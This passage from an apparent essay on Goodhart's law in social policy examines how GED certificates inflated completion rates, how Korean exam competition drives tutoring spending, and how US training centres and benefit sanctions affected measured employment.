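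| High-school graduates who didn't attend college | 3.6% higher | 10.6% higher |

*Averages after adjustment, as reported by Heckman and colleagues.*

Knowledge poorly explains the graduates' higher wages. Before high school, future certificate holders had nearly the same distribution of cognitive ability as future graduates who didn't go on to college, and clearly more ability than other dropouts. Yet their wages were later close to those of the other dropouts.

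Heckman and colleagues think certificate holders lack persistence and related traits. Holders also leave jobs early, and they divorce and fail in the military more often. They go to college at higher rates than other dropouts, but few finish more than one semester. A tendency to leave things unfinished could produce all of these outcomes, while a gap in maths or reading probably could not. However, scores on the armed forces test partly reflect personality, so adjusting for them removes some of the effect of persistence along with the effect of knowledge.

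The comparison also can't show whether school builds persistence or whether persistent pupils are the ones who stay. Heckman and colleagues take the graduates' remaining lead as a sign that finishing school has an effect of its own. They may be right, but the same lead would appear if employers were only paying for a trait that pupils already had at twelve.

The small benefit for women fits the persistence explanation. In one analysis of the 1979 survey, a third of the women who dropped out did so because of pregnancy or marriage, while men were much more likely than women to cite reasons such as disliking school, doing badly or being expelled. A woman who left to have a baby may be as persistent as any graduate, and so may the veterans.

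### Dropouts who gained from passing

An average effect near zero could hide a real benefit for some people. Tyler, Murnane and Willett, in *Estimating the Impact of the GED on the Earnings of Young Dropouts*, found one by using the fact that states set different pass marks. Someone with a low score might pass in a lenient state and fail in a strict one, while someone with a higher score would pass in both. Their estimate was

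effect = (low scorers in lenient states − low scorers in strict states) − (high scorers in lenient states − high scorers in strict states),

where each term is average earnings. The first bracket contains the effect of the certificate plus any general difference in pay between the two sets of states. The second contains only the general difference, so subtracting it should leave the effect of the certificate. In an invented example, low scorers earn $10,000 in lenient states and $9,000 in strict ones, and high scorers earn $11,000 and $11,200. The estimated effect is 1,000 − (−200) = $1,200, or about 13 per cent of what a low scorer earns without the certificate.

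Tyler and colleagues estimated that the certificate raised the 1995 earnings of young white dropouts on the margin of passing by 10 to 19 per cent. They found no statistically significant gain for nonwhite dropouts. The study covered 80,000 people five years after they took the test, according to Brown University, where Tyler worked. People with scores that low rarely go on to further education, so Tyler and colleagues interpret the gain mainly as the effect of a signal to employers.

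This is a better design than adjusting for test scores, because people with the same score differ mainly in where they live. But it assumes the certificate is worth the same to high scorers everywhere. In a strict state, holders are more skilled on average, and employers who know this may pay more for the certificate. High scorers there would then earn more than those in lenient states, and subtracting that difference would overstate the certificate's benefit to low scorers in lenient states.

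Murnane, Willett and Tyler (2000), in *Who Benefits from Obtaining a GED?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different survey. They looked at men aged 27 in the early 1990s and found that, among those who had left school with very weak skills, men with the certificate earned more than men without it. Heckman and colleagues reply that this study can't separate the effect of the certificate from the differences between men who chose to get one and men who didn't.

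The economists Melissa Clark and David Jaeger found that immigrants who held the certificate but no other American credential earned more than native-born dropouts. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's main employment survey. When a certificate holder didn't report a wage, the survey's staff filled in the wage of a high-school graduate. The data therefore already included part of the equivalence that the researchers wanted to test. Heckman and LaFontaine left out the filled-in wages, compared the same people before and after they got the certificate, and found no effect on wages.

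Another way to test the signal is a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above a pass mark with people just below it, who should be nearly alike. But people who fail the GED can retake it, and those who keep trying until they pass are likely to be more determined, which is the trait in dispute. Jepsen, Mueser and Troske (2016), in *Labor-Market Returns to the GED Using Regression Discontinuity Analysis*, used Missouri records and a method that allows for retaking. They found no significant effect on women's employment or earnings. Men earned significantly more in the second year after the test but not in later years. Certification raised enrolment in further education by 4 to 8 percentage points.

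These results conflict less than the dispute suggests. Many dropouts score well above the pass mark, and employers may learn little from their certificates that they couldn't find out in other ways. Dropouts with very weak skills have less other evidence to offer, so the certificate may get them better jobs, but only until their employers have seen them work. That would also explain why the gain for men in Missouri faded, although Tyler and colleagues still found a gain after five years.

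All these people took the test before a major redesign in 2014, which moved it to computers, cut it from five parts to four and tied it more closely to what high schools were teaching. The testing company lowered the pass mark in 2016. A harder test should make the certificate better evidence of knowledge, but the test would still take hours rather than years, so there is no obvious reason the certificate would become much better evidence of persistence.

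### Pupils who leave because the test exists

The comparison so far has been between dropouts with a certificate and dropouts without one. But some certificate holders would have earned a diploma if the test hadn't been available.

In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Heckman, Humphries and colleagues (2012) estimated how many pupils leave school because they can take the test instead. Pupils who plan to take the test differ from those who don't, so the researchers studied what happened when policy changed rather than comparing individual pupils.

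- When higher pass standards cut the GED pass rate by 6 percentage points, the high-school dropout rate fell by 1.3 points.
- When Oregon introduced a GED programme inside its high schools, graduation rates fell by 4 per cent.
- When California began giving certificates to civilians, the dropout rate rose by 3 points.

The three reforms took place at different times, and one made the certificate harder to get while the other two made it easier. Dropout rates moved in the expected direction each time, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. A single reform would be weak evidence, because other things may have changed at the same time, for example in California in 1974.

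Pupils' own accounts support this. In a 2002 federal survey, 40.5 per cent of dropouts said they left partly because it "would be easier to get the GED", the second most common reason after missing too many days of school. They were right that it was easier. Many had probably also heard that the certificate was equivalent to a diploma, and employers and colleges gave them some grounds to believe it. In polls, 96 per cent of employers said they accepted applications from certificate holders for jobs that required a high-school degree, and 98 per cent of colleges accepted the certificate in place of a diploma. The polls didn't measure whether employers and colleges treated those applications the same as graduates' applications.

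### More completions and fewer diplomas

The completion rate, which is the indicator here, can now rise by two routes:

years of attendance and persistence → diploma → recorded completion

a few dozen hours of study → test pass → certificate → recorded completion

Suppose that in a state without the certificate, 800 of 1,000 pupils graduate and 200 drop out. The state then introduces the certificate, and the dropout rate rises by 3 points, as it did in California. Now 770 pupils graduate and 230 drop out, and 100 of those who drop out pass the test. If officials count certificates as completions, the completion rate rises from 80 per cent to 87 per cent, although 30 fewer pupils have diplomas.

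If all 30 extra leavers pass, the other 70 holders would have dropped out anyway. Those 70 raise the indicator, but most of them earn about what they would have earned without the certificate. A few do benefit, such as those with very weak skills who get a better first job and those who go on to finish a college course. None of the 70 seems to lose anything except the time spent on the test.

For the 30 pupils, the indicator rises while their prospects probably get worse. On the table's adjusted wages, male certificate holders earn about 4 per cent less per hour than graduates, and female holders about 8 per cent less. The actual loss from leaving school could be smaller, because part of the graduates' lead may reflect persistence that these pupils would have had either way. It could also be larger for anyone who leaves intending to pass the test and never does. The evidence that the test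 draws pupils out of school is stronger than the evidence about how much they lose by leaving.

The effect on freedom is harder to judge, since the test adds an option and removes none. A sixteen-year-old who has to earn money or look after a child is freer with the test. But one who leaves school because he wrongly believes the certificate is worth as much as a diploma might have stayed if he had been better informed, and he may find fewer jobs open to him later.

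National figures show a pattern similar to the invented example. Between 1970 and 2000, the dropout rate among Americans in their early twenties fell if certificate holders count as graduates, but rose if they count as dropouts. Heckman and colleagues also calculate that, if certificates are not counted, the graduation rate of black men was no higher in 2000 than in 1960. Much of the apparent narrowing of the gap with white men came from certificates earned in prison.

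This is a causal failure, and counting a certificate as a completed education comes close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, though the people involved mostly meant well. The failure required very little optimization pressure. Officials funded a cheap and plausible programme, and pupils who were tired of school chose the easier of two routes they had been told were equivalent. Cameron and Heckman attribute the certificate's growth mainly to government subsidies, some for adult education programmes that produced certificates and some for further education that required one. Nobody searched thousands of policies for the highest completion rate, and 87 per cent is hardly an extreme value.

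## Exam competition in South Korea

Exam competition in South Korea gets harder for pupils the more everyone tries, whereas American officials raised the completion rate by offering an easier alternative to the diploma. No single regulator controls the Korean competition. Families buy evening lessons from tutoring firms, and schools and universities rank the pupils. Together they have pushed exam scores and degree attainment to the top of the international range, even though Korean governments have tried to restrain private tutoring since the 1970s.

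### Scores, degrees and tutoring

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, runs the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds. In the 2025 round, Korea averaged 526 in science (OECD average 482), 501 in reading (461) and 522 in maths (463), according to 김 (2026), *한국 학생 OECD 최상위권 유지…읽기는 전세계 동반 하락*. The OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* equates a year of learning with roughly 20 points, which would put Korean pupils two to three years ahead of the OECD average.

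In 2021, 69.3 per cent of Koreans aged 25 to 34 had finished university or junior college, the highest share in the OECD, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Youth Higher Education Completion Rate Ranks 1st in OECD*. Korea still ranked first in the OECD (2025) comparison. The OECD average is 48 per cent, up from 27 per cent in 2000, according to the OECD's *Educational attainment at an all-time high* (2025).

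Most Korean pupils have private lessons, many at commercial academies called hagwons. The Ministry of Education and Statistics Korea (now the Ministry of Data and Statistics) survey spending on these lessons every year.

| Year | Total spending (trillion won) | Pupils with private lessons | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23.4 | 75.5% | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 26.0 | 78.3% | 7.2 |
| 2023 | 27.1 | 78.5% | 7.3 |
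| 2024 | 29.2 | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| 2025 | 27.5 | 75.7% | 7.1 |

*Private education of elementary, middle and high-school pupils.*

The 2025 total is roughly 20 billion US dollars. The Korea Times (2026) gives that year's hours as a figure for high-school pupils, but they probably cover all pupils, because the article also applies the 75.7 per cent rate to high-school pupils, and that rate is for all pupils. People disagree about why spending fell. In The Asia Business Daily (2026), the education ministry partly credits its own after-school programmes and broadcast lessons. The Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations told The Financial News (2026) that families' real incomes had stagnated and they could pay no more. One year's figures can't settle the disagreement, but a fall in the number of children can't be the whole explanation, because the participation rate also fell.

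Private lessons take up time that pupils elsewhere have free. *한국 교육의 고비용ㆍ고부담 양상과 AI의 활용 가능성* (2026), an article from the Korea Labor Institute, reports that in 2012 Korean pupils spent 3.6 hours a week in after-school private classes, compared with an OECD average of 0.6, but less time on homework, at 2.9 hours compared with 4.9. The article also cites a 2025 survey in which 46.7 per cent of high-school pupils slept less than six hours a night. In a ministry survey the same year, 27.3 per cent of high-school pupils said they slept during lessons.

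In PISA 2022, 22 per cent of Korean pupils were dissatisfied with their lives, compared with 18 per cent across the OECD, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Although Academically Top-Tier... 22% of Korean Students "Dissatisfied with Life"*. The gap is moderate, and Korean pupils were more likely than most to feel safe at school and to feel that they belonged there.

### Two students and one place

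A good is positional when its value to one person depends on how much of it other people have. A place at a leading university is positional because places are limited and employers use the university's name to compare applicants. A pupil who studies longer moves up the ranking and pushes down someone else, who then studies longer too. Eventually everyone has lost sleep and money and ranks roughly where they started.

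Suppose Mina and Joon are equally able and compete for one place worth 100 points to either of them. Each can study for two or five hours an evening, and each hour subtracts 5 points for money spent and sleep lost. If they study equally long, each has a 50 per cent chance of getting the place. If one studies longer, that student has an 80 per cent chance and the other has a 20 per cent chance.

| | Joon studies 2 hours | Joon studies 5 hours |
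|---|---|---|
| **Mina studies 2 hours** | Mina 40, Joon 40 | Mina 10, Joon 55 |
| **Mina studies 5 hours** | Mina 55, Joon 10 | Mina 25, Joon 25 |

*Chance of the place × 100, minus 5 for each hour.*

If Joon studies for two hours, Mina does better by studying for five (55 points instead of 40). If he studies for five, she still does better with five (25 instead of 10). The same is true for Joon, so both study for five hours and get 25 points each. If both had studied for two, their ranking would have been the same and each would have had 40 points.

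This assumes that the extra study teaches them nothing useful. If each of them learned something worth 10 points outside the exam, they would each end up with 35, still less than 40. If it were worth 20, they would each have 45 and be better off for having competed. How wasteful Korean tutoring is therefore depends on how much pupils learn from the last hours they add.

National scores give only weak evidence about the effect of tutoring. Tutoring spending rose by 3.2 trillion won between 2022 and 2024, yet Korea's PISA scores fell between 2022 and 2025. Reading fell by 14 points, and The Korea Times' *Korean 15-year-olds' reading ability drops considerably over past 3 years* (2026) calls the falls in maths and science statistically negligible. We would expect this if the extra lessons mostly cancelled each other out. But the OECD average fell by 15 points in reading and 11 in maths, so tutoring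 may have kept Korean maths scores from falling further.

### Status and the birth rate

*Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2024) argues that the competition also lowers the birth rate. Parents in its model care how their child's education compares with that of other children. When one family spends more on tutoring, other children fall behind, and their parents spend more to catch up. Economists call this a status externality, because each family's spending creates costs for others that it doesn't pay. This makes raising a child more expensive, so parents have fewer children.

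A much simpler model than theirs shows the mechanism. A family has an income of 100. Each child costs 20 plus whatever the parents spend on tutoring, *e*. The parents choose their own consumption *c*, the number of children *n* and *e* to maximize

log *c* + log *n* + 0.2 × log(*e* − *s* × *ē*),

where *ē* is what other families spend on tutoring per child and *s* is the strength of the status motive. If all families are alike and *s* is 0.5, they have 1.5 children on average and spend 13.3 on tutoring for each. If *s* is 0, they have 2 children and spend 5 on each. Parents spend half their income on their children in both cases, but with the status motive more of it goes on tutoring and it pays for fewer children. (The numbers are invented.)

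Kim and colleagues simulate many households that differ from one another, with settings chosen to reproduce Korean patterns. Their data on family size and education spending come from an annual survey that has followed a sample of 5,000 Korean households since 1998 (online appendix, 2023). According to *Fertility is a collective action problem. Can it be tackled with taxation?*, a summary of the paper, the poorest families typically have 1.8 children and the richest about 2, which fits the idea that keeping up is hardest for the poor.

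When the researchers remove the status motive from the model, fertility rises by 28 per cent. The same increase would have raised South Korea's 2022 rate, the lowest in the world, from 0.78 children per woman to about 1.0. A stable population needs more than twice that, so even on this estimate most of the shortfall has other causes.

The figure is also uncertain because it depends a lot on how the model is built. In the working version by Kim and colleagues (2022), the same experiment raised fertility by only 15 per cent, and the later estimate is nearly double that. The researchers have separate evidence that one family's tutoring spending affects what others spend. This supports the claim that the motive exists, but nobody can observe Korea without that motive to check the estimate. Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) have since applied the idea to other countries.

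In the model, tutoring is partly competition and partly real learning, so a policy that reduces the competition also reduces some of the learning. Kim and colleagues calculate that the best policy for the current generation combines a 22 per cent tax on education spending with moderate payments to parents. In their calculations, this policy would raise fertility by about 11 per cent and cut education spending by 39 per cent, but would leave later generations with fewer skills.

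### Closing the academies at ten

A limit that applies to everyone should solve Mina and Joon's problem. If neither can study past the second hour, each gets 40 points and neither falls behind. Korean authorities have tried this by making hagwons close at night. In 2009 hagwons had to close at 10 p.m. in Seoul, while neighbouring Gyeonggi Province let secondary pupils stay until 11, according to The Korea Times' *Hagwon Curfew to Be Set at 10 p.m* (2009). A presidential adviser had proposed a police-enforced 10 p.m. limit and dropped the plan when lawmakers and the education ministry objected, but that July the ministry and the ruling party agreed on a national 10 p.m. limit.

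Tutoring spending fell after 2009, and the government gave the curfew much of the credit. Provinces changed their rules at different times, so economists could compare how tutoring changed where the curfew had tightened and where it hadn't. They found that tightening it did not significantly reduce spending or total tutoring hours. High-school pupils, whose families were the least willing to cut back, took more of other kinds of private tutoring instead. Spending later rose to a record in 2024.

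The curfew still seems to have done some good. Pupils slept more where it applied, though they also spent more time on the internet for fun. After Gyeonggi tightened its limit, pupils there grew about 0.17 cm a year more than pupils in Seoul and were more satisfied with their sleep. These effects are small, and some other change in one of the two regions may explain them. If pupils slept more but their lesson hours didn't fall, families most likely moved lessons to earlier in the day or to weekends, which would have made the competition less tiring.

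Substitution may also make the competition less fair. If Joon's parents can pay for a tutor at home after ten and Mina's can't, he gets 55 points and she gets 10, which is worse for her than having no curfew. Korean families differ enough in what they spend for this to matter. In 2025, households earning at least 8 million won a month spent 662,000 won a month per pupil, and those earning under 3 million spent 192,000, according to The Financial News (2026). Han, an economist at the Korea Development Institute, found that because a child has only so many hours, parents under strong competitive pressure buy better tutoring rather than more of it, which a limit on hours does little to prevent.

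### What a degree still brings

If this were an extremal failure, the link between education and opportunity would weaken or reverse at Korea's level of education. The evidence on degrees mostly suggests otherwise. NCEE, an American education policy centre, notes that South Korea essentially built a new school system in the later twentieth century. The Asia Business Daily's *Public Education Spending for Korean University Students Only 68.5% of OECD Average* reports that 56.2 per cent of all adults now have a tertiary qualification, well below the share among the young. Many young graduates therefore have a choice of work that their parents did not have.

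The gains also reached poorer families. Of young Koreans with less-educated parents, 45 per cent have finished tertiary education, compared with 26 per cent across the OECD. That is still far below the 85 per cent among Koreans with a graduate parent. Family background explains 7.7 per cent of the variation in Korean science scores, compared with an OECD average of 11.6 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea near top but lags behind China and Japan*. Tutoring hasn't made Korean scores unusually dependent on parents' money, which is a little surprising because parents pay for it.

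Graduates also still earn more. The OECD's 2022 note on Korea reports that they earned 86 per cent more than people who hadn't finished upper secondary school, while people who stopped after upper secondary earned 33 per cent more than that same group. Graduates therefore earned about 40 per cent more than people who stopped after upper secondary (1.86 ÷ 1.33). But a wage gap can't show that everybody gained. If employers use degrees to sort applicants, people without one look worse as degrees spread, and the gap persists even if graduates learned nothing. A young Korean who would rather go straight to work at eighteen may have less real freedom to do so than her grandparents had, because nearly everyone she competes with has a degree.

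### High scores with less pressure

Estonia scores about as well as Korea but has no tutoring industry on Korea's scale. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Summary of Estonia's PISA 2025 results* (2026) gives averages of 527 in science, 499 in reading and 508 in maths, so Korea is clearly ahead only in maths. Estonian pupils rated their lives at 7.4 out of 10, slightly above the OECD average of 7.2. In 2015 they averaged 7.5, while Korea ranked 43rd of 47 for life satisfaction in the same round, according to The Japan Times (2017).

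This is a problem for the extremal account, much as ADVANCE was for the idea that low blood sugar is dangerous in itself. If scores as high as Korea's made pupils unhappy, Estonian pupils should be unhappy too. Estonia's results therefore make it more likely that the damage in Korea comes from how pupils reach high scores. Estonia does have more bullying than average, with 27 per cent of pupils bullied at least a few times a month, compared with 20 per cent across the OECD.

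Culture could explain part of the difference. In the 2015 ranking, Japan, Korea, Taiwan, Macau and Hong Kong occupied five consecutive places near the bottom. All five have high test scores and intense exam competition, but they may also share habits in answering surveys, which the OECD warns can distort comparisons between countries. Their rankings alone don't show how much each factor contributes. Turkey ranked below all of them with much lower test scores, so pupils can also be dissatisfied for other reasons.

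Korean adults are dissatisfied as well. The Korea Times' *Koreans live long, but not happily, OECD data shows* (2026) reports that the country ranks first of 38 for housing but near the bottom for social connections, job quality and life satisfaction. Housing therefore seems unlikely to explain the dissatisfaction, although a national ranking is a poor guide to what a young couple pays for a flat in Seoul. Work is a more likely explanation. Koreans aged 15 to 29 rank 31st of 38 for life satisfaction, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Out of Ten Young Koreans Have Experienced 'Burnout'*, and burnout is concentrated around the time they start work, after school exams are over.

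The harm probably comes from the extreme effort that competition produces, and little of it from the scores themselves. For a single family, exam rank is a good proxy, because a higher rank gives a child more options. It fails for the country as a whole, because one child's rank rises by lowering another's. This is a causal failure that arises from poor coordination among many agents, as we would expect from Manheim's result about such cases. The harm probably also grows faster than the hours of study, because the first evening lesson may replace television while the last one replaces sleep.

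Bad jobs may be a cause of the exam competition as well as an alternative explanation for the unhappiness. In the example, three more hours of study raise a student's chance of the place by 30 percentage points but take away 15 points, so they are worthwhile only if getting the place is worth over 50 points more than missing out. If the student who missed out could still find decent work, the difference might fall below 50 points, and both students would stop at two hours even without a curfew. Han similarly recommends that the government address the reasons parents feel so much pressure instead of regulating tutoring superficially.

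## Employment raised by placement targets, sanctions and compulsion

A government that wants more people in work can pay agencies to place them, cut the benefits of those who don't take jobs, or punish people for being idle. Each method can raise the employment rate, whether or not people are free to refuse the work. American training centres, Swiss benefit offices and Soviet courts are examples of the three methods, in order of increasing pressure, although the American pressure was on the centres rather than on the people looking for work.

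### Training centres with placement targets

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) was the largest federal training programme for poor Americans from 1982 until Congress replaced it in 1998. More than 600 local centres offered classroom courses, subsidized jobs with private firms and help with job search. People joined voluntarily, and the centres had wide discretion over whom to admit and how to train them. In return, the government judged each centre by how many of its trainees had jobs when they left the programme, or 13 weeks later, and by the wages of those with jobs.

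According to Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, a centre that met its targets could add as much as 20 to 30 per cent to its budget. Staff couldn't take the money as bonuses, but the centre could spend it more flexibly than its regular funds.

The programme's goal was to raise trainees' earnings and employment above what they would have been without training. For one person,

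effect = earnings with training − earnings the same person would have had without it.

A placement rate counts everyone who finds work, including people who would have found it without help. Suppose one centre admits 100 people, of whom 82 find work and 80 would have done so without help. Another admits 100 people with weaker skills, of whom 50 find work and 30 would have done so without help. The first centre has the higher placement rate, at 82 per cent against 50 per cent, but it has put only two extra people into work, while the second has put 20.

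The government adjusted each centre's target for the local economy and the kinds of people it trained. This would have solved the problem if the adjustment had predicted what each centre's trainees would have done without training, but it used only a handful of recorded characteristics. One of the successor programme's measures compared people's earnings before and after training. That doesn't solve the problem either, because people often look for training after losing a job, and their earnings would recover somewhat anyway, as with the hospital admissions in Camden.

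Early results can also be misleading because good training sometimes leads to more training. A woman who enrols in a nursing course after leaving a centre may earn nothing for the next year and much more for the rest of her life, but she counts as a failure at 13 weeks.

Officials used these measures because randomized evaluations were expensive and too slow for managers who might have to decide next month which courses to offer. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, note that one such evaluation of just 16 centres took seven years and, on one estimate, cost over $21 million.

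### Placements compared with measured effects

Researchers can use the National JTPA Study, a randomized evaluation, to check the measures that are cheap to collect against the expensive one. At the 16 centres, accepted applicants were randomly assigned either to a group that could use the programme or to a control group that had to wait 18 months. Surveys recorded everyone's work and earnings about 18 months after random assignment, and those of a smaller sample at about 30 months.

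An experiment can measure a programme's average effect on a group but not its effect on each person, because nobody is both trained and untrained. Heckman and his co-authors therefore sorted the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, race, education, recent work and training centre, separately for men and women. For each group, they calculated the programme's effect and the average score on the official measures. If the measures were good indicators of the programme's effect, groups with higher placement rates should have gained more from it.

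| Difference in the official measure | Associated difference in the 30-month earnings effect, women | Associated difference in the 30-month earnings effect, men |
|---|---|---|
| Employment on leaving, 10 points higher | −$207 (393) | +$367 (587) |
| Employment 13 weeks later, 10 points higher | −$187 (624) | +$1,872 (984) |
| Hourly wage on leaving, $1 higher | −$1,730 (1,281) | −$1,406 (1,653) |

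*Calculated from the regressions of Heckman and colleagues. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.*

None of these estimates is clearly different from zero, although men's employment after 13 weeks comes close. Heckman and colleagues ran 32 such comparisons, using four official measures and four measures of effect for each sex. Twenty of the estimates were negative, which they describe as a perverse relationship. But only one of the 32 was significant at the 5 per cent level, and we would expect one or two by chance. The results are better evidence that the placement measures were almost unrelated to effects than that the relationship was negative.

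Women on welfare show how a group can look bad on placement but gain a lot. Receiving welfare predicts lower earnings, so a centre that wanted a high score had reason to avoid these women. Over 30 months, however, the programme raised their earnings by an estimated $3,624, while women who weren't on welfare earned $947 less than they would have without it. (The loss could be due to chance, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant.)

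Other programmes give similar results, with exceptions. In the Job Corps, a residential training programme for young people, researchers compared centres that had ranked in the top third for three years running with centres that had ranked in the bottom third, and found no systematic difference in how much they helped their trainees. In the most favourable study, of a programme that trained welfare recipients for a single job as home health aides, placement and wages tended to be higher where the programme's effects were larger. Heckman and colleagues suggest that early results were more informative there because the trainees were similar, took the same course and had little reason to study further afterwards.

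### Choosing people who would do well anyway

Critics of placement targets mostly worried about "cream skimming", in which centres admit the applicants with the best job prospects and turn away the rest. There is some evidence that this happened. One study estimated that Tennessee's placement rate would have fallen from 70.7 to 61.6 per cent if eligible people had entered the programme at random, though part of that gap reflects who chose to apply. Staff didn't always follow the incentive. At the centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, they favoured applicants with lower expected earnings, apparently to help those most in need.

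Cream skimming seems to have reduced the programme's total earnings gains only slightly, because the people with the best prospects gained about as much as most others. In a follow-up chapter, *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) estimated that women between the 20th and 90th percentiles of earnings gained a fairly constant amount, around $800 over 18 months. This estimate assumes that training doesn't change anyone's earnings rank, so that the median trained woman can be compared with the median untrained one. But a woman whom a centre turned away to protect its score still lost an option that the law was meant to give her.

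Selecting trainees by expected placement is an extreme case of regressional failure. High-scoring schools kept part of their lead when measured again, but expected placement has almost no correlation with the goal, so selecting harder on it does not increase the training's effect.

The 16 centres had volunteered, and the data cover only people whom staff had already accepted, so the relationship might differ among all applicants. Heckman and colleagues also couldn't measure whether the targets made staff work harder. If the targets did, every trainee might have benefited, even though the scores were useless for comparing groups of trainees.

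### When a trainee left the books

Centres could also raise their employment rates without finding anyone a job. They recorded whether a trainee was employed on the day they closed her case, and they chose the day. Under an earlier programme, centres had kept some people on their books for two or three years after last seeing them, to avoid reporting them as failures. JTPA therefore required centres to close a case once a trainee had gone 90 days without services.

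The 90-day rule still let centres choose when to close a case. If a trainee had a job on the last day of training, the centre tended to close her case that day, before she could lose the job. If she had no job, the centre waited until she found one, or until day 90 if she didn't. Courty and Marschke estimate that the reported employment rate would have been about 20 per cent lower if centres had reported everyone on the last day of training.

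In an invented example that matches their estimate, 48 of 100 trainees have jobs when training ends. Another 12 find jobs within the next 90 days, some for only a week or two, so the centre reports 60 per cent. But 12 of the first 48 may have lost their jobs in the meantime, and the number at work may never exceed 48 on any day.

Centres could also choose whether to close cases before the end of the financial year or hold them over. Suppose a centre needs a 64 per cent employment rate to win an award and has closed 100 cases, 66 of them with jobs. It also has five unemployed trainees whose cases are still open. If it closes those cases now, its rate falls to 66/105, or 62.9 per cent, and it loses the award, so it holds them over until the new year. With 75 successes, it could close all five and still reach 71 per cent. With 50, it would miss the award either way, so it may as well close them.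 Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the data. It's hard to see how this timing could help trainees, since a person's need for support doesn't depend on how close the centre is to its target.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Courty and Marschke concluded that this metric manipulation had a negative effect on the programme's true goal. The centres that did it most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee, which they took as a sign that tracking dates used up staff time. Badly run centres might also have had more reason to manipulate their figures, so the comparison leaves some doubt about the cause. Courty and Marschke later cautioned that their earlier study relied on the federal guidelines, while the states had set many of the actual rewards.

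In 1990 the Department of Labor began replacing measures taken when trainees left the programme with measures taken three months later, including weeks worked and earnings over those three months. This made the figures harder to manipulate, because a centre can't time three months of employment as easily as a single day. In the randomized data, however, the later measures usually predicted the programme's effects no better than the earlier ones, and often worse. The government still didn't know what would have happened to the trainees without the programme.

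A measure this poor may never have had a useful link to its goal, in which case Goodhart's law isn't needed to explain its failure. To test for this, Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, propose comparing the measure's correlation with the true goal before and after an organization begins to reward it. If the correlation falls, people are probably gaming the measure. Data from a public-sector organization were consistent with gaming.

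### Cutting benefits

Unlike placement targets, which put pressure on agencies, benefit sanctions put pressure on unemployed people by reducing their income if they miss an appointment, apply for too few jobs or turn one down. Supporters of sanctions usually argue that long unemployment damages people's prospects and that taxpayers are entitled to expect claimants to look for work.

In Switzerland, an official first warns a claimant that her benefit may be cut, then hears her explanation and decides whether to cut it. Lalive, van Ours and Zweimüller (2005), in *The Effect of Benefit Sanctions on the Duration of Unemployment*, found that both warnings and cuts made people leave unemployment sooner. People who were never sanctioned also left unemployment sooner if their office had a stricter policy, presumably because the threat was enough. Van den Berg, van der Klaauw and van Ours (2004) likewise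 found that sanctions substantially increased the rate at which welfare recipients in Rotterdam moved into work.

These studies follow people only until they leave unemployment. *How effective are unemployment benefit sanctions?* (Arni, Lalive and van Ours, 2013) used Swiss registers to follow them afterwards. People who had received only a warning kept their new jobs as long as they otherwise would have, but earned less. Those whose benefits were cut also earned less, and they lost or left their jobs sooner. In the 2009 version of the paper, warnings and cuts both led more people to leave the labour market. Someone who gives up looking for work lowers the unemployment rate without raising the employment rate, so a government should choose carefully which rate it uses to judge a sanction.

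Sanctions weren't randomly assigned, and people who receive one probably differ from those who don't. The researchers dealt with this mainly through timing. If the rate of job-finding jumps just after a warning, and people couldn't have predicted exactly when the warning would come, the warning is the likely cause. The same model also allowed for lasting differences between people. The method is reasonable, but it depends on assumptions that a randomized trial wouldn't need.

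A small loss in pay can outweigh the gain from starting work sooner. In an invented example, a claimant receives 2,900 francs a month in benefits and would find a job paying 4,200 next month, but a sanction pushes her into one paying 4,000 today. She gains 1,100 francs in the first month and then loses 200 every month, so after about six months she is worse off overall. If she would otherwise have spent another two years without work, the sanction would have left her better off financially.

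Later research has mostly found similarly mixed effects. *The Impacts of Benefit Sanctions* (Pattaro, Bailey and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 94 quantitative studies from several countries. The labour-market studies consistently found that sanctions raised employment in the short term, but also led to worse and less stable jobs later on and to more people leaving the labour market. A German study by van den Berg, Uhlendorff and Wolff (2022) found that sanctioned young welfare recipients started work sooner but at lower wages, and that some dropped out of the labour market. Germany could withdraw young people's entire basic benefit until its constitutional court ruled in 2019 against cuts of more than 30 per cent.

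British results are less favourable even on employment. The Department for Work and Pensions (2023), in *The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes*, found that sanctioned claimants moved into paid work more slowly than others and earned less when they did. The department itself imposed sanctions, so it had no obvious reason to make them look ineffective. But sanctions weren't randomly assigned, and claimants with chaotic lives may be both more likely to miss appointments and slower to find work.

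### Poor jobs and health

Unemployed people have worse health on average than people with jobs, and governments often cite this as a reason to move them into work quickly. But the average for people with jobs includes both good and bad jobs, and sanctions seem to push people towards the bad ones.

Butterworth, Leach and colleagues (2011), in *The psychosocial quality of work determines whether employment has benefits for mental health*, followed 7,155 Australians through seven years of a national household survey. They rated jobs by how demanding and complex the work was, how much control the worker had, how secure the job was, and whether the pay seemed fair. They measured mental health with a short questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

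Unemployed people scored lower than employed people overall, but about the same as or higher than people in the worst jobs. People who moved from unemployment into a good job gained 3.3 points on average. Those who moved into one of the worst jobs lost 5.6 points, while those who stayed unemployed lost 1.0.

Each person rated both her job and her own mood, so someone who was becoming depressed might have described an ordinary job as unbearable. Chandola and Zhang (2018), in *Re-employment, job quality, health and allostatic load biomarkers*, avoided part of this problem by measuring allostatic load, an index of the wear that chronic stress causes, based on physical readings such as blood pressure, cholesterol and markers of inflammation. They studied 1,116 British adults aged 35 to 75 who were unemployed in 2009 or 2010, and compared those who later found work with those who didn't.

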